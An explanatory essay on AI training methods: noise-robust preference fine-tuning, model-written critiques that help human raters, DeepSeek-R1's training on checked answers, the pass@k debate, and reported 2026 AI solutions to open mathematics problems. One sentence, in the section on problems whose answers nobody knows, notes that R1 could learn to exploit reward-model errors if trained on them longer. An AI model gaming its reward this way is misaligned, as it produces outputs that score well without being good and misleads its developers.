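More recently, *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) tested a method of the same name on simulated robot arms. The method fine-tunes diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. It handles wrong comparisons differently, by counting how many comparisons the policy is consistent with and requiring consistency with only a share 1 − γ of all the comparisons. The developer sets γ to the largest share of comparisons that might be wrong.

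In one task, the arm had to pass obstacles and reach a finish line, and the comparisons favoured passing on the left. The original policy did so in 20% of runs. The table shows this percentage after fine-tuning with RoDiF and with three other DPO-related methods.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| CPO | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| IPO | 63 | 47 | 58 |
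| SimPO | 43 | 9 | 21 |

RoDiF lost only four points when 30% of the comparisons were flipped. But CPO lost none, so wrong comparisons do little to explain why it scored lower than RoDiF. IPO and SimPO did better with 30% flipped than with 20%, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the results. On four other tasks, RoDiF still moved the robot towards the preferred behaviour with 30% flipped. The share of runs showing that behaviour rose from 20% to 66% in a block-pushing task, but only from 23% to 33% in a sorting task.

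The test was also easier than real rating would be. On the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues raised γ along with the flip rate, and they found that the method works only when γ matches or slightly exceeds the true rate. A developer with real raters would have to guess that rate. The researchers also generated the comparisons without human raters. They recorded preferred and unpreferred movements, paired every preferred movement with every unpreferred one, and reversed some pairs at random, so each recording appeared in many pairs, most of them in the correct order.

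Vatsa and colleagues say that RoDiF assumes no particular distribution of errors. This is true of their guarantee that the ideal policy remains among the acceptable ones as long as no more than a share γ of the comparisons is wrong. But other policies may be acceptable too. If a misconception shared by raters makes 20% of comparisons wrong, the ideal policy agrees with 80% of them, and a policy that reflects the misconception agrees with all of them. With γ = 0.2, both policies are acceptable. The smoothed loss used in practice still falls slightly with each extra agreement, so it favours the policy with the misconception.

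### Critiques written by models

One way to reduce errors that raters share is to have a model point out an output's flaws before people rate it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's critiques found more flaws without taking appreciably longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but people also found more major and critical ones, and they gave the answers lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

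In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Real errors in code are hard to use for training because raters may miss them. So the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them, which let raters check whether a critique had found a known mistake. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

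CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred reviews by people with CriticGPT's help to reviews by unaided people 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) rounds this to 60% and describes it as people with help outperforming those without. The figure measures how often raters preferred the aided reviews, not how many more bugs people caught.

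But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with it deleted some of its comments, so they made these errors less often than CriticGPT alone, but still more often than unaided people. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing among them by length and predicted quality, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

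They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This fourfold difference exaggerates how much critiques help a reviewer, because the critic also chose which answers to review. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not think the critic had found a serious problem.

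In the test closest to comparative feedback, an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to judge, and the critic often could not spot the bugs in the wrong solutions either. Training against raters may similarly favour errors that are hard to spot, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing critiques and other aids on such errors.

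A critic can also turn independent errors into shared ones. If five raters each judge a comparison wrongly 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If a critic cuts each rater's error rate to 10%, but they all make the same mistakes because they follow it, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent biases of this kind. They did not test whether training a model on the assisted judgments would make it write better code, because the experiment was too expensive.

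## Mathematics learned from checked answers

A model trained on people's comparisons of answers picks up the mistakes that most of those people share. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no human judge, because a program can check whether the model's final answer matches. The result of this check is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no human demonstrations or comparisons after its initial training on text.

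### Sixteen attempts at each problem

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the details of its training. Each step had three parts:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, putting its reasoning before its final answer.
2. A program rewarded each solution for a right answer and for following the required format. For coding problems, it ran the solution against a set of tests.
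3. Training raised the probability of solutions that scored above the average for their question and lowered the probability of the rest.

The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the size and direction of its update depend on

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all follow the format, each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87 and the others each get −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

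This machine feedback is comparative, since an attempt's score depends on how the other attempts at the same problem did. Unlike a human comparison, it doesn't depend on which answer people find convincing. Suppose a model that has copied the demonstrators in the worked example makes 16 attempts at a misconception question, each with a 35% chance of being right. At least one attempt will be right 99.9% of the time, and training then favours the right answer even though most people reject it.

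For a yes/no question, training on checked answers has no advantage over imitation, because a developer who knows the right answer could use it as a demonstration. In mathematics, the known answer may be a single number, and the model has to find the reasoning that leads to it, so nobody needs to write that reasoning down.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Guo and colleagues report that this is far above the average human contestant's score. The best contestants would be harder to beat, but neither they nor average contestants supplied R1-Zero's demonstrations.

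### The case against human reasoning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues argue that when a model has to replicate human thought processes, its performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", because it can't explore better ways to reason. They add that people's written solutions often leave out where they checked their work or changed their minds.

A model trained by imitation can beat its best demonstrator when the demonstrators' errors are independent, so imitation does not always limit a model to its demonstrators' level. Whether human examples would hold back later reinforcement learning is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for R1-Zero. DeepSeek hypothesized that they would when it decided to skip supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero's success shows that the fine-tuning stage was unnecessary, but not that it would have been harmful.

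R1-Zero's reasoning also depended on human examples. Its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from web pages and e-books, along with some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this training enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select among them.

### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

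R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, starting with several thousand demonstrations. DeepSeek says its main motive was to improve the product for users.

The demonstrations started as R1-Zero's own solutions, and people mostly changed their style rather than the mathematics. DeepSeek kept the solutions with right answers and a readable format, and annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

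The table gives scores in per cent at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese olympiad for high-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After further demonstrations | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
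| Finished R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning when it scored 59.0 on AIME, so that score is weak evidence that the demonstrations set a ceiling. Comparing the finished models is fairer, and the results are mixed. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. The demonstrations may not be the reason for the lower scores, because DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, which made it slightly less accurate.

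### New ability or more reliable answers

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model give right answers that it previously gave by chance. The formula for the ideal model under a drift penalty, π* ∝ π₀ exp(r/β), shows why the two are hard to separate. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then on each problem

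odds of a right answer after training = odds before training × e^(1/β)

Training can't raise odds that start at zero, but a language model gives almost every text some probability. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Strictly speaking, training has only changed how often the model produces an output it could already produce, but anyone using the model would call this a new ability.

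Researchers therefore ask what the base model can do in a realistic number of attempts. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each one. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

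For example, suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 16% for the base model and 45% for the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once rises above 99%, while the trained model's reaches only 50%.

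Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could, and concluded that the base model's ability sets the upper limit on the trained model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. A stronger demonstrator can show a model solutions it would almost never find itself, while reinforcement learning has to start from the model's own attempts.

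### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also right, and reports that the trained models do better at every k by this measure.

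Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes every test. They also read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard school-level problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Some of the gains may reflect greater reliability rather than new abilities, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

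The losses came largely from training for too long on problems the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such problems, so they gave every wrong attempt a negative reward. This moves probability away from the model's usual wrong answers, and some of that probability can go to right ones.

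Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions whether the reversals are real. Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, and for three of them the base model's lead at high k could have been due to chance. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because unfinished attempts count as wrong. In one test with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts and the trained model on 12.2%.

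Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems and a limit four times as long. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One was 7.6 points ahead on a single attempt but 2.0 points behind at 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had sometimes solved. On these, the trained models settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The checker could not prevent this because it had checked answers only to the training problems. On a new problem, a model that has learned to give its most likely answer more often can settle on a wrong one, much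 as low-temperature sampling does.

The developers of ProRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, say that longer training does extend what a model can solve, though ProRL was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test. Theory suggests that both sides can be right. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake the trained one if training lowers success on enough of the hardest problems the base model can solve, but need not otherwise.

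Two other papers support the view that training reshapes existing abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems where right solutions are rare, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models and found that training changed their outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors. But Yue, Chen, Yang and their colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a model the size of R1-Zero.

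### Imitation before reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning starts from a model's own attempts, a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on average, then 16 attempts will all fail 98% of the time. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) doubts that such training could by itself give advanced reasoning to a model like GPT-2. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs outside help before rewards can teach it anything on problems it almost never solves, and proposes a curriculum.

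Demonstrations can also help. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek's models. They fitted a curve to the scores from each training run and estimated that scores would level off at 74.3 with reinforcement learning alone, 76.9 with imitation alone, and 78.1 with imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

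The best time to switch from imitation to reinforcement learning was when the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped falling. With a stronger form of reinforcement learning, the estimated final level was 81.1 after switching early and 85.7 after waiting. Continuing to imitate long after the loss began rising again reduced what reinforcement learning could add.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, depended on the demonstrations far more. The table shows its average score on the same mathematics benchmarks.

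| Demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | Best score after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000, chosen to be hard | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

Ding and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning after 200 steps in these tests, so the table probably understates how much reinforcement learning can add. But it did not improve the model that had seen no demonstrations, and it most improved the model that had seen the most. This is evidence against the idea that demonstrations necessarily limit what a model can learn afterwards. It does not show that human solutions would work as well, because these demonstrations came from models that had learned through reinforcement learning.

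### Problems whose answers nobody knows

Verifiable rewards require an answer that a program can check. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems with known answers and left out proofs because they are hard to check. A solution with faulty reasoning still earned the full reward if its final answer was right.

DeepSeek scored R1's answers to open-ended requests with reward models trained on another model's judgments. It used these reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with longer training R1 could learn to exploit their errors. Rubrics have a similar weakness, since a model usually has to apply them.

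Proofs are now easier to check because a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even when no person has proved the result. A developer can then let a model make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. In that setting, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) measures useful performance, so it matters if training makes a model stop finding solutions that it used to find only rarely.

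In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, for a success rate of about 9%. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that month, with the main result proved in Lean.

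Nobody had solved these problems before, so no training set could have contained a human solution. The average mathematician, the best one and a majority vote had all failed on them, which means the AI systems passed every version of the demonstrator ceiling. The systems could still draw on human ideas in published mathematics, and people may have contributed more directly to the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

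The results also don't show which part of the training made them possible. OpenAI has not disclosed how much its models learned from human demonstrations, from human comparisons and from checked answers, or whether formal proofs served as a reward. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours can make many attempts, so a low success rate per attempt might have been enough. Outsiders can't sample from the models or their base models, so they can't repeat Yue and colleagues' test to see how much reinforcement learning added.
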